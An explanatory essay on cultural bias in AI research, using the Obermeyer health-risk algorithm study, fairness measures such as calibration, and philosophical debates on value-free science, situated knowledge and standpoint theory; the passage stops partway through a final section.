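# Cultural bias in AI research: how researchers' values shape AI systems, and what audits in health care show

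## What does it mean to call an AI system, or the research behind it, biased?

Hospitals in the United States have used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care. The company that developed it left race out of the inputs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. As a result, the hospital they studied passed over Black patients who were in greater need than some of the White patients it put forward. The company had trained the score to predict the cost of a patient's care, and the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

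It is hard to say exactly what was biased in this case. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and the developers may have had no opinion about race. But they chose to predict spending, and people with different training or a different experience of hospitals might have chosen something else. The idea of cultural bias in AI research extends this suspicion to the whole field. AI researchers share a professional culture and hold particular places in society, and their assumptions may pass into the systems they build without anyone intending it. Whether this happens, and how much of the unfairness in AI it explains, depends partly on how people make these systems and partly on what "bias" means.

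### How developers build a predictive model

A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a number. Developers build it from past records whose outcomes they already know. The facts are the model's inputs, and the outcome it has to predict is its label. For the patient-risk score, the inputs came from one year of insurance claims (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs), and the label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. During training, a computer adjusts the formula until its outputs come as close as possible to the labels across all the records. The developers can then run the formula on new people, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and the resulting number is their score.

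A score has no effect until somebody acts on it, usually by setting a threshold. The hospital in the 2019 study automatically put forward every patient above the 97th percentile of risk for its care programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. So people choose the records, the inputs, the label, the threshold and how the score is used, and only the model fitting runs by itself.

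The label a model is trained to predict deserves particular suspicion because it is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Insurance databases record spending to the dollar but have no column for "need for care". Deleting a sensitive input such as race does not fix a bad proxy, and the other inputs may still carry bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a parole model that ignores ethnic origin but counts previous offences. If the police have historically treated one group more harshly, the count still brings the effects of that treatment into the model.

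### How developers build a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts text. Its developers collect huge amounts of writing, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. They then train a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) to predict the next word in each passage. In effect, the next word is the label, and millions of writers supplied these labels without knowing it. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

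Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but has no settled way of dealing with a user. To give it one, developers train it further on examples they have selected and pay people to rate its answers, so that training rewards the kind of answer the raters prefer. Companies also write principles for how the model should behave and train it to follow them. Developers can do without raters' preferences for mathematics and computer code, where a program can check whether an answer is right, but no such check exists for tact, political balance or good advice about a marriage.

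Businesses and users also shape a model's answers. A business that builds a product on the model gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user may never see, and may add filters that block certain requests or replies. What the user writes then steers the model too. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, so a slant in the final answer may come from people who wrote on the internet, the raters, the people who wrote the principles, the business or the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence that the selection of pretraining data greatly affects how a system behaves. It also discusses methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples, which is roughly what one would need to say whose slant it was.

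### Three meanings of one word

"Bias" entered English through the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weight that makes a ball curve, as Ghosh and Wilson (2025) recount in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*. Statisticians, probably beginning with Ronald Fisher, made it a technical term for the difference between an estimate's average and the true value. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased in this sense because it departs from the true weight in a consistent direction, even though nobody has been wronged.

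In debates about AI, the word more often means an unfair disadvantage to a group. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who brought the term into computer science in 1996, reserved it for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes random errors, even harmful ones, and systematic differences that are fair. Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that ranks older adults ahead of younger ones for flu vaccination. Because flu is more dangerous to older people, ignoring age would be less fair. By contrast, the patient-risk score has little statistical bias as a prediction of cost but seriously disadvantages Black patients.

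Bias can also mean a slant that comes from a point of view, and it may be impossible to name a standard to measure that slant against. For example, if a website requires users to register under their real names, somebody has to decide whether a stage name, a married name or a name in another script counts. The decision depends on that person's idea of a real name, and there is no correct answer to check it against. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *From Bias to Positionality*. They observe that "bias" always implies "relative to" something, and for language models they prefer the term "positionality", meaning the social position from which a person or a model describes the world.

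Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biased systems by the origin of the bias, and researchers still use their three kinds.

*Preexisting bias* comes from society and exists before the system is built. If most of the doctors in a translation system's training text are men, the system may translate "doctor" with a masculine form even when the sentence makes clear that the doctor is a woman.

*Technical bias* comes from the constraints of building a system, especially the need to put loosely defined social concepts into a form a computer can process. For instance, many datasets record only two genders, and a system that relies on them will misclassify anyone who belongs to neither.

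*Emergent bias* appears only in use, when the setting or the users differ from those the designers had in mind. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025) cites Virginia Eubanks's research on how algorithms designed for surveillance and policing cause new inequalities in welfare and social services.

One system can have more than one of these kinds of bias. The patient-risk score combined a preexisting bias, unequal access to care, with a technical one, the decision to measure need in dollars.

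Most researchers do not say which of these meanings of bias they intend, by Ghosh and Wilson's count. They read 189 papers on bias in AI systems and language models, published in four leading venues over about ten years, and found that 155 of them, or 82%, gave no working definition of bias. Other writers, including Murray-Rust and colleagues, now repeat this figure, but it depends on not counting a formula as a definition. Of the 155 papers, 61 gave examples instead of a definition, and the other 94 gave only a mathematical measure. If a mathematical measure counts as a definition, the share without one falls to 61 of 189, about a third.

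One paper in Ghosh and Wilson's collection illustrates the reason for their stricter rule. It measures gender bias in image search by the difference between the numbers of men and women in the results. This measures how far the results are from parity, but doesn't explain why parity is the right standard or who is worse off without it. The findings also depend on which papers a review covers. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review of papers on bias between cultures, found that only 25% lacked a concrete definition, though no more than 45% gave clear moral reasons for their choices.

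### Auditing a system from outside and from inside

An algorithmic audit is a systematic test of how a system treats different groups. Companies rarely open commercial systems to inspection, so most auditors work from outside. Their standard method is the counterfactual swap, in which they change one demographic detail in a case, keep everything else the same, and compare the system's answers.

Das and colleagues trace the method to an experiment on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and gave each résumé a distinctively White or a distinctively African-American name at random. An applicant with a White name had to send about ten résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about fifteen.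 Since chance alone decided which résumé got which name, differences in skill or experience cannot explain the gap. (The two economists were themselves building on British studies that go back to 1970, so the method is older than its usual credit.)

Swaps have limits. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out in the same paper that, strictly, they measured the effect of how a name sounds, which is not quite the effect of race. Kusner and Loftus add that most aspects of ethnicity are harder to change than a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. The patient-risk score shows a worse problem, because race was not among its inputs. An auditor who changed "Black" to "White" in a patient's file would have got exactly the same score and might have declared the system fair.

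An audit from inside exposed the bias in that score. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the predictions, the label and the patients' later medical records, so they could compare the score with how ill people turned out to be, and train models on other labels to see what changed. They argue that outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess at its mechanism. Das and colleagues keep the word "audit" for tests from outside, which makes some sense because independence from the developer is part of an audit's purpose. But inside access is usually more useful for finding out why a system treats two groups differently.

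### Calibration

An auditor with scores and outcomes in hand still needs a test to apply. The one that matters most for the patient-risk score is calibration: people with the same score should have the same average outcome, whatever their group. If Y is the outcome and R the score, this says that for groups A and B

E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B],

where E stands for the average. Some authors ask in addition that the score equal the actual frequency, so that of the people with a score of 60%, about 60% go on to have the outcome. The invented numbers below pass both versions. They describe a score that predicts admission to hospital within a year and takes only two values.

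| Score | Group A: patients | Group A: admitted | Group B: patients | Group B: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 80 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 | 360 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

If a score is calibrated across groups, a doctor can read a score of 60% the same way for a patient from either group. But whether it is calibrated depends on which outcome is chosen as Y. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the patient-risk score was well calibrated across race when Y was cost, but badly calibrated when Y was illness.

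Calibration can also conflict with other reasonable measures of fairness. If the hospital in the table calls in everyone with the higher score, it calls in 80 of the 800 people in group A who would have stayed well enough not to need it (10%), and 240 of the 600 such people in group B (40%). The rates differ because more of group B is at high risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be calibrated and have errors balanced between the groups only when prediction is perfect or the groups have the same overall rate of the outcome. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for decisions made at a threshold.

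### Three claims and their evidence

Complaints about bias in AI tend to run together three claims that could be true or false independently.

One claim is about knowledge in general. People make knowledge from a particular social, historical and bodily position, which affects what they notice and what they think to ask. Philosophers call this situated knowledge, and people were arguing about it before machine learning existed. The evidence for or against it comes from the history of science, such as cases where newcomers to a field saw something in familiar data that established members had missed, and from philosophical argument about whether evidence alone can ever settle what to accept. The error rates of a hospital algorithm are barely relevant to it.

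A narrower claim is that the culture of AI researchers shapes the systems they design. Evidence for this has to be about researchers and their decisions: what they say they value, what they choose when they have a choice, and ideally what happens when different teams build the same system from the same data. Das and colleagues looked for such a connection in 38 models that judge the emotional tone of Bengali text. They found that many of the models favoured one gender, religion or nationality, but found no statistically significant relationship between these biases and the demographic backgrounds of the people who had made the datasets. This is weak evidence against the claim, because there were only 19 datasets, mostly from developers of similar background, and a person's religion or nationality is different from the habits of a profession.

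The final claim is that AI systems reproduce the inequality of the societies they come from. Audits and studies of the records that developers train on provide direct evidence about this. The claim could hold even if AI researchers had no common culture, because accurate records of unequal spending are enough to produce an unequal score. The patient-risk case is therefore strong evidence that systems reproduce inequality, but much weaker evidence about the culture of the people who build them. To show that culture mattered, one would need evidence that developers with other assumptions would have picked another label. Obermeyer and colleagues report that predicting cost was standard across the industry, and that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies did the same. This may reflect a shared professional habit, or only that everyone had the same billing data.

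## Can researchers who occupy a place in society reach objective results?

Philosophers disagree about whether researchers can reach objective results if they always work from some position in society. They have argued about this mostly with examples from toxicology, biology and physics. Much of their disagreement arises because "objective" has at least three meanings.

### Truth to the facts, freedom from values, and procedure

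In one sense, a claim is objective if it is true to the facts, whoever is looking. A room, for example, has one temperature even if it feels hot to one visitor and cold to another. Thomas Nagel called a description that depends on no viewpoint the "view from nowhere". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains how, on Nagel's account, people arrive at this idea. They realise that things in the world cause their perceptions, and that these things also affect one another and can exist unperceived, so their real nature need not resemble the way they look. People then try to describe that nature apart from any perspective.

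It is hard to check whether a description is objective. Scientists compare theories with observations, but more than one theory usually fits the observations they have. Jones's fingerprints on the murder weapon could mean that he is the killer, or only that he once cooked with the knife. A failed prediction does not prove a theory wrong either. When astronomers test Newton's laws, they also make assumptions about the planets' masses and how telescopes work, and any of these assumptions could be wrong instead. The physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that his colleagues had to rely on "good sense" to decide what an experiment meant. If he was right, scientists' conclusions depend partly on their own judgment as well as on the evidence.

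In another sense, research is objective if the researchers' moral and political values played no part in it. Philosophers have argued most about this sense, and the next few pages are mainly about it.

Objectivity can also belong to a procedure that corrects individual error. An English person may call a day in Durham hot and a Mexican visitor may call it cold, but both will accept that the thermometer reads 21°C. Early thermometer makers still had to assume something about how fluids expand, and mercury, air and water gave different readings between freezing and boiling point. Scientists preferred air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. This gave them a reading that does not depend on who takes it. Random assignment did a similar job in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, because the economists did not choose which name went on each résumé.

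A result can be objective in one of these senses but not in another. The patient-risk score is the same whoever calculates it, so a clerk's prejudice can't affect it, but it still misled hospitals about who was ill.

### The value-free ideal

According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in deciding which scientific claims to accept. Max Weber distinguished four points at which values can affect science: when researchers choose a problem, gather evidence, accept an answer, and apply it. Almost everyone agrees that values influence the choice of problems and the use of results. A government may fund cancer research because it cares about cancer patients, and nobody trusts the findings less for that reason. The dispute is about whether values should influence how researchers gather evidence and accept answers.

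Even there, the ideal permits some values. A researcher who fits a curve to data has to choose between a simple curve and a more complicated one that passes closer to the points. Most philosophers regard simplicity, accuracy and explanatory power as epistemic values, meaning that they are signs that a theory is true or at least worth believing. The ideal excludes values such as justice, profit, loyalty to a party and concern for the environment. (Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, doubts that the line is so clean. She argues that a preference for simplicity can itself carry political assumptions, and contrasts it with a preference for theories that allow for many different kinds of thing.)

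Much of the ideal's appeal comes from the history of science. Nazi Germany condemned relativity because Jewish physicists had developed it. The Soviet state sentenced the biologist Nikolai Vavilov to death because his genetics did not suit its ideology, and he died in prison. Tobacco companies paid for research that favoured tobacco. The ideal also has a democratic argument behind it, which the philosopher Gregor Betz puts first in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). Elected institutions are supposed to choose a society's goals, but if experts' moral views are hidden in their findings, a few unelected people choose some of those goals instead.

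Whether scientists can keep values out of their research is a separate question from whether they should. Showing that nobody fully succeeds does not show that trying is a mistake, just as the fact that some people lie does not show that it is wrong to try to be honest.

### Rudner's argument

The best-known argument against the ideal is six pages long. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, begins by throwing out the arguments that people on his own side usually gave. They had pointed out that the decision to have a science at all is a value judgement, that scientists choose their problems, and that a scientist is only human, a "mass of predilections". Defenders of the ideal had easy answers. Decisions about whether to do science and what to study come before the science itself, and human weakness is a thing to be minimised. Rudner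 wanted an argument that would hold even for a perfect scientist. It goes like this:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to be mistaken.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

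His examples come from factories. Before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, we would want to be very sure, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A statistician who tests a hypothesis at the 5% level likewise accepts a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when there is none, and no fact about the world makes 5% the right number. Philosophers call the remaining risk of error, whether of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

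One reply to premise 4 is that most scientists have never weighed the ethics of the 5% level, because they learned it in a statistics course. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference when they join it, and can then decide whether to accept a hypothesis by applying those standards, without moral reflection. This may clear individual scientists of making a value judgement, but somebody set the standard. If it suits some purposes better than others, the whole profession now makes the same value judgement without noticing.

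### How the cost of error sets a threshold

The dependence on costs can be made exact. Suppose a test gives a patient a probability p of having a serious infection, and a doctor has to decide whether to treat. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, with cost C_FP. Failing to treat a sick one is a miss, with cost C_FN. (Each cost measures how much worse the mistake is than the right decision would have been for the same patient.) If the doctor treats, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the patient is healthy with probability 1 − p. If the doctor does not treat, it is p × C_FN. Treatment has the lower expected cost when

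p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The table works this out for a patient whose probability of infection is 0.3.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Treat |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Do not treat |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do not treat |

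The patient and the evidence are the same in every row. The doctor should treat if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally bad. Only this ratio matters, so nobody needs an absolute unit of suffering, although even a ratio can be hard to agree on.

Institutions already behave roughly like this. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, compares emergency rooms with courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. They differ, for good reasons, about which mistake is worse, and neither has misjudged the probabilities.

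### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability and stop there

The formula also offers a possible defence of the value-free ideal. It separates the probability from how bad each error would be, so perhaps scientists can supply the probability and leave the second judgement to somebody else. Richard Jeffrey (1956) gave this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses.

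His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Laboratory tests make it probable, but not certain, that the batch contains no active virus. That probability may be too low to accept the batch as safe for children, but high enough if a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so there is no single answer to how bad a mistake would be. Choosing the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. The problem is worse for a scientific law, since people will rely on it in countless decisions with different stakes. If the scientist just reports the probability, the physician and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

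Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that reporting a probability of 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. This is consistent, but it leaves rather unclear what scientists are doing when they report a probability. Jeffrey acknowledged other difficulties. His view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and none existed. It also didn't fit scientific practice well, since textbooks of electrodynamics print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He allowed that such problems might be fatal to his own view, but thought Rudner's would still fail.

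In the table, Rudner's objection about second-order error is more serious the closer a patient's estimate is to the doctor's threshold. Suppose the estimate of 0.3 could easily have been 0.2 or 0.4. A doctor whose threshold is 0.1 will treat in any case and can ignore the uncertainty, but one whose threshold is 0.33 can't, because they would treat at 0.4 and not at 0.3. So a scientist who leaves the range out of the report has in effect judged that no reader's decision depends on it. Sometimes that is obviously true, but when it isn't, someone has to think about what readers will do with the number.

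Jeffrey's division of labour is natural for predictive models. The model outputs a probability, and the hospital chooses the threshold. But this division keeps values out of the model only if no value judgement went into producing the probability.

### Douglas on the choices before the final number

Douglas argues that researchers make such judgements at every stage. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that regulators used in setting policy. Researchers fed rats one of three doses of dioxin for two years, kept other rats as a control, and then made slides of the rats' livers. Someone had to record from each slide whether there was a tumour, and of what kind. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

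The slides were the raw data. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to put it in a category, and errors have foreseeable results. Recording too few cancers makes dioxin look safer than it is and regulation too weak, while recording too many makes industry pay for unnecessary precautions. An industry-sponsored re-reading of the slides helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Jeffrey's scientist, who only reports probabilities, would have to calculate them from these readings, after the doubtful slides had already been classified.

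In practice, scientists often can't estimate the uncertainty at each step and carry it through to the end. For example, studies of disease in human populations use death certificates, which are sometimes wrong, especially for certain rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well enough to include them in a calculation. Douglas also repeats Rudner's objection that scientists must still judge whether each estimate of uncertainty is good enough.

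She also doesn't think scientists can hand the moral part of the job to someone else. An ethical overseer would need to follow the research at every stage, with authority to change it, and would still miss risks that only the specialists could see. For example, before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a question hardly anybody outside the laboratory could have thought of. Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was negligible.

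Scientists still may not believe a claim because they would like it to be true. Douglas distinguishes between using values to decide how much evidence a claim needs, which she thinks is legitimate and often required, and using them in place of evidence, which she forbids. She calls observing this distinction detached objectivity. The distinction can be hard to enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scientist who dreads the consequences of wrongly accepting a hypothesis and so picks a statistical model likely to count against it. He might be sensibly cautious or arguing towards a conclusion he had already reached, and other people, perhaps even the scientist himself, may be unable to tell which.

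Rejecting the value-free ideal need not be alarming, because objectivity involves more than freedom from values. Douglas lists seven other meanings people give the term, and several are tests that a value-laden study could pass. For example, scientists trust that electrons exist because they can use them to make images of other things. They trust a result more if independent methods lead to it, or if different observers agree on it without conferring. Her list also includes agreement by a suitable group after real argument, though she admits that nobody has settled what makes a group suitable.

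### Betz's defence

Betz gives the most direct answer to Douglas. He grants that if scientists must choose between "dioxin causes cancer" and "dioxin does not", their values will help to decide, but he denies that they have to choose, because they can hedge. If the slides are ambiguous, they can report results for a range of readings, and if two models of the effect of low doses are plausible, they can run both. They can also say that an outcome is possible, or that it follows from certain assumptions, and policy makers can work with such statements.

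Betz thinks Rudner's point that even a hedged claim could be wrong overlooks how weak a claim can get. Nobody seriously doubts that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia, although in principle we could be mistaken about both. A scientist can weaken a claim until it is just as secure. In the extreme case she reports that she does not know, and she can be quite certain of that. Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors. It distinguishes six levels of understanding, from processes that scientists hardly understand to quantities for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. Experts who know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, for example, should say so without giving a number.

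Betz shows that scientists can always say something without taking a significant inductive risk. I doubt this is enough to defend the value-free ideal, because the safest statements are often the least useful.

An author who hedges more is less likely to be wrong but tells readers less, so how far to hedge is itself a decision with consequences. A report that a heatwave "may or may not" become more likely can't be wrong, but a city could do nothing with it. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or money to find every uncertainty and test what depends on it, though he regards this as a practical obstacle to an ideal still worth approaching.

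The dispute is still open. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but repairs it for people who advise governments, because they have to put their findings into a form that policy makers can use. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's answer with newer theories of rational belief. The two sides are closer than they seem on what a careful researcher should do. Douglas wants scientists to state the values behind their choices, and Betz wants them to show how the results change when the choices do. A developer could do both for a predictive model by training it on several labels and publishing the results side by side.

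Either remedy, though, requires researchers to notice that they have made a choice. The pathologist knows that a slide is doubtful, but researchers won't think to vary an assumption that everyone in the laboratory shares, because they won't recognize it as an assumption.

### Haraway's situated knowledge

Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, argues in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that all seeing depends on particular equipment. She attacks the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. A dog has few cells for colour vision but a large area of its brain for smell, and an insect has compound eyes. Engineers assembled the published photographs of the outer planets from digital signals and added colour, though the results look like simple records of what is there. None of these pictures is false, but each comes from an instrument that picks up some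 things and misses others.

She draws the same conclusion about people. For her, objectivity "means quite simply situated knowledges", by which she means accounts whose makers can say where they were looking from and can answer for it. Someone who claims to speak from no position cannot be called to account, so she finds the view from nowhere irresponsible as well as impossible.

In the same essay, Haraway rejects relativism, the doctrine that every perspective is as good as any other, almost as fiercely, though readers sometimes take her argument for it. She had once hoped to counter hostile science by showing how scientists construct their facts, but she came to think that this approach, taken too far, had merely given feminists "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics". Relativism, she writes, is "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". The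 relativist also avoids saying where she stands and what would count against her. Haraway wants to keep the idea of a "real" world that people can describe more or less faithfully.

So some partial perspectives must be better than others. In her words, "not just any partial perspective will do". She thinks there is good reason to look from below, as people with little power do, since they are less likely to be taken in by the god trick. But she warns against romanticising them. Seeing from below takes skill, and belonging to a group does not by itself give someone that skill. She doesn't provide a way to tell which perspective is better for a given question, and she holds that nobody can know this in advance.

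### Harding's strong objectivity

The philosopher Sandra Harding tried to turn the preference for looking from below into something closer to a method. Harding (1993) begins *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* with the observation that, in the 1970s and 1980s, feminist researchers in biology and the social sciences uncovered a large amount of sexist bias in work that had passed all the normal checks. She asks how people with an open political agenda could produce less distorted results than people trying to be neutral.

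Harding thinks carelessness only partly explains the earlier scientists' errors, and that stricter use of the usual methods would not have caught them all. Those methods are good at catching biases that differ between researchers. If one laboratory's prejudice affects its results, another laboratory will fail to repeat them. But if both laboratories have the same prejudice, the second will confirm what the first one found. When nearly everyone in a field shares an assumption, an experiment will challenge it only by luck.

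Harding's remedy is strong objectivity, which requires researchers to examine their own background assumptions as critically as their data. She calls the conventional version, with its neutrality and its rules of testing, weak objectivity because she thinks it isn't rigorous enough. She argues that researchers should begin from the lives of people their field has left out, to get some distance from assumptions that everyone around them shares. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, she argues that a standpoint outside a discipline makes it possible to judge the discipline's own standards.

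Standpoint theory goes back to Hegel's discussion of masters and slaves and to Marx's idea that workers could understand capitalism in ways that owners could not. It holds that knowledge is situated, meaning that it depends on the knower's social position, and that a standpoint people have achieved through critical reflection on their position can give them an advantage in knowledge.

Harding takes her best illustration from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women have done most of the work of looking after bodies and houses, which frees men in the ruling groups to spend their days on abstract matters. The better women do this work, the less men notice that it is work, and it comes to seem natural. A sociologist who starts from men's daily lives may never ask who does it, while one who starts from women's daily lives will ask why it falls to women and how that affects the economy and the state.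 These questions also concern men's lives, and anyone, including a man, can start from women's lives to pursue them. Much of the answer may lie with the people at the centre of society who make the policies.

The advantage is therefore in the questions researchers ask, and it is not automatic. Harding writes that a good starting point does not guarantee an objective account, but she also makes the much bolder claim that it is necessary for maximising objectivity. That claim is plausible for the sociology of housework, but it is hard to see what starting from marginalised lives would change in research on the charge of the electron. Critics such as Susan Haack have raised this objection.

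### Longino's community of critics

Longino agrees with Harding that individuals cannot clear themselves of shared assumptions by trying harder, but she draws a different lesson from it. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she moved objectivity from the person to the community. A researcher may be as prejudiced as anyone, provided that other people are in a position to find the prejudice and make something of it. In her words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, a method of inquiry is objective "to the degree that it permits transformative criticism". She gives four conditions:

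- *Venues for criticism.* The community has places such as journals and conferences where members can challenge one another's evidence, methods and assumptions.
- *Uptake.* Criticism has an effect. Over time, people change their beliefs and practices in response to it.
- *Shared standards.* Critics and defenders have some standards in common, so that a criticism can be relevant to what the other side cares about.
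- *Tempered equality of authority.* What someone says counts because of the argument and the person's competence, and wealth or status cannot settle the matter.

Longino added the word "tempered" to her requirement of equal intellectual authority in a later book, *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Without that qualification, a passer-by would have the same say on vaccine trials as an immunologist. She allows authority to vary with ability and training, but not with sex, race or political power.

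A field could meet the first three conditions and still fail. Its members could publish everything, argue constantly and change their minds when they lose, yet all come from the same few universities and share an assumption that none of them has ever heard anyone doubt. Their debates would lack only the people who might question it. This is why Longino thinks a community needs a diversity of perspectives, and why she considers shutting out competent people a defect in the science as well as an injustice.

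Longino and Harding disagree about which perspectives matter. Longino's conditions favour variety in general, while Harding thinks that, in an unequal society, the perspectives of those with the least power have something particular to offer. Longino's position is easier to defend because she makes no claim about who is likely to be right, but it gives researchers less guidance on whom to listen to when they can't listen to everyone.

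### The bias paradox

These accounts seem to share a flaw. Feminist critics of science argued that nobody is impartial, but they also complained that much science was partial to men. If all knowledge is partial, they need to explain why partiality is a fault. Either impartiality is possible and the view from nowhere remains a standard, or it is impossible and the critics have only replaced one bias with another. The philosopher Louise Antony, herself a feminist, named this the bias paradox in 1993.

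Antony's own answer was to reject the idea that bias is bad in itself. Many linguists think children can learn a first language from a limited and messy sample of speech only because they are born with a bias towards expecting languages to take certain forms. Scientists, too, need hunches about which of the endless possible explanations to take seriously. Antony argued that a bias is good if it leads towards the truth and bad if it leads away from it, and that we find out which by investigation, as with any other question. In a drug trial, the assumption that women's bodies work like men's is a bad bias because it leads to the wrong doses.

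This dissolves the paradox, but the reasoning is circular. To sort biases by whether they lead to the truth, we need some truths to check them against, and we got those with the help of our other biases. Antony, who followed W. V. Quine in treating the theory of knowledge as a branch of science, accepted that we can't get outside the circle. We can still use well-tested beliefs to check doubtful ones. Thermometers improved in much this way, before anyone had a perfect one to compare them with.

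Her answer also helps with the charge of relativism. Beliefs reached from different positions need not be equally good, just as two witnesses who stood in different places may still have seen the accident. Kukla (2008) describes objectivity as "epistemic accountability to the real" and holds that some standpoints offer better access to objective truths than others.

Longino's account is more vulnerable here because her conditions cover how a community argues but not whether its conclusions are correct. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity is ultimately only agreement about standards that depend on context. Diversity would then be good for political reasons, but Longino would not have shown that it improves knowledge. A defender can answer that scientific criticism includes experiments, whose results often go against everyone's wishes.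 But a community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong, and Longino would have to call it objective.

### Does a standpoint really bring an advantage?

If we have to investigate which biases help, we also have to investigate Harding's claim that starting from marginalised lives produces less distorted results. Cassandra Pinnick argued in 1994 that this claim is empirical and that standpoint theorists had not produced the evidence for it, because they had not compared the record of research done from a marginalised standpoint with that of other research.

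Defenders can point to feminist researchers, who drew attention to drug trials that enrolled only men and to studies of primate societies in which researchers watched mainly the males. These cases are good evidence that a whole field can share a mistake for a long time, and that people with a different outlook sometimes catch it. They are weaker evidence that such people have a general advantage, because defenders picked cases that had succeeded. No one has counted the times when an outsider's hunch led nowhere, or when an insider found the error first.

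Alison Wylie and Kristen Intemann reply with a more modest version of the claim. Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, argued in 2003 that standpoint theory should not assume that the oppressed automatically know better, or that all members of a group think alike. Whether a social position helps depends on the subject and the question. Domestic workers may know a great deal about their employers' lives because their jobs depend on it, while the employers can get by knowing very little about the workers' lives. This gives the workers no advantage in chemistry. Intemann added in 2010 that a community achieves a standpoint by examining how power has shaped its research. She treats the advantage as an empirical hypothesis about particular cases, and thinks the best version of standpoint theory is close to Longino's empiricism.

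So the claim becomes testable, at least in principle, and Pinnick's demand becomes fair. But the test is harder to run if a standpoint has to be achieved. If a diverse team does no better than a uniform one, a defender can always say that the diverse team's members had the social positions but had not yet done the reflecting. To rule this out, someone would have to specify beforehand what counts as achieving a standpoint, then compare teams that have achieved one with otherwise similar teams that have not. Without such comparisons, the thesis that knowledge is situated has much better support than the thesis of advantage.

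### What each position can call objective

People who hold these positions would judge the patient's 0.3 probability of infection differently. Someone who takes "objective" to mean true to the facts will call the figure objective if it matches the actual frequency of infection among similar patients. This can be checked for a group but never for one patient, and only after somebody has decided which patients count as similar and what counts as an infection.

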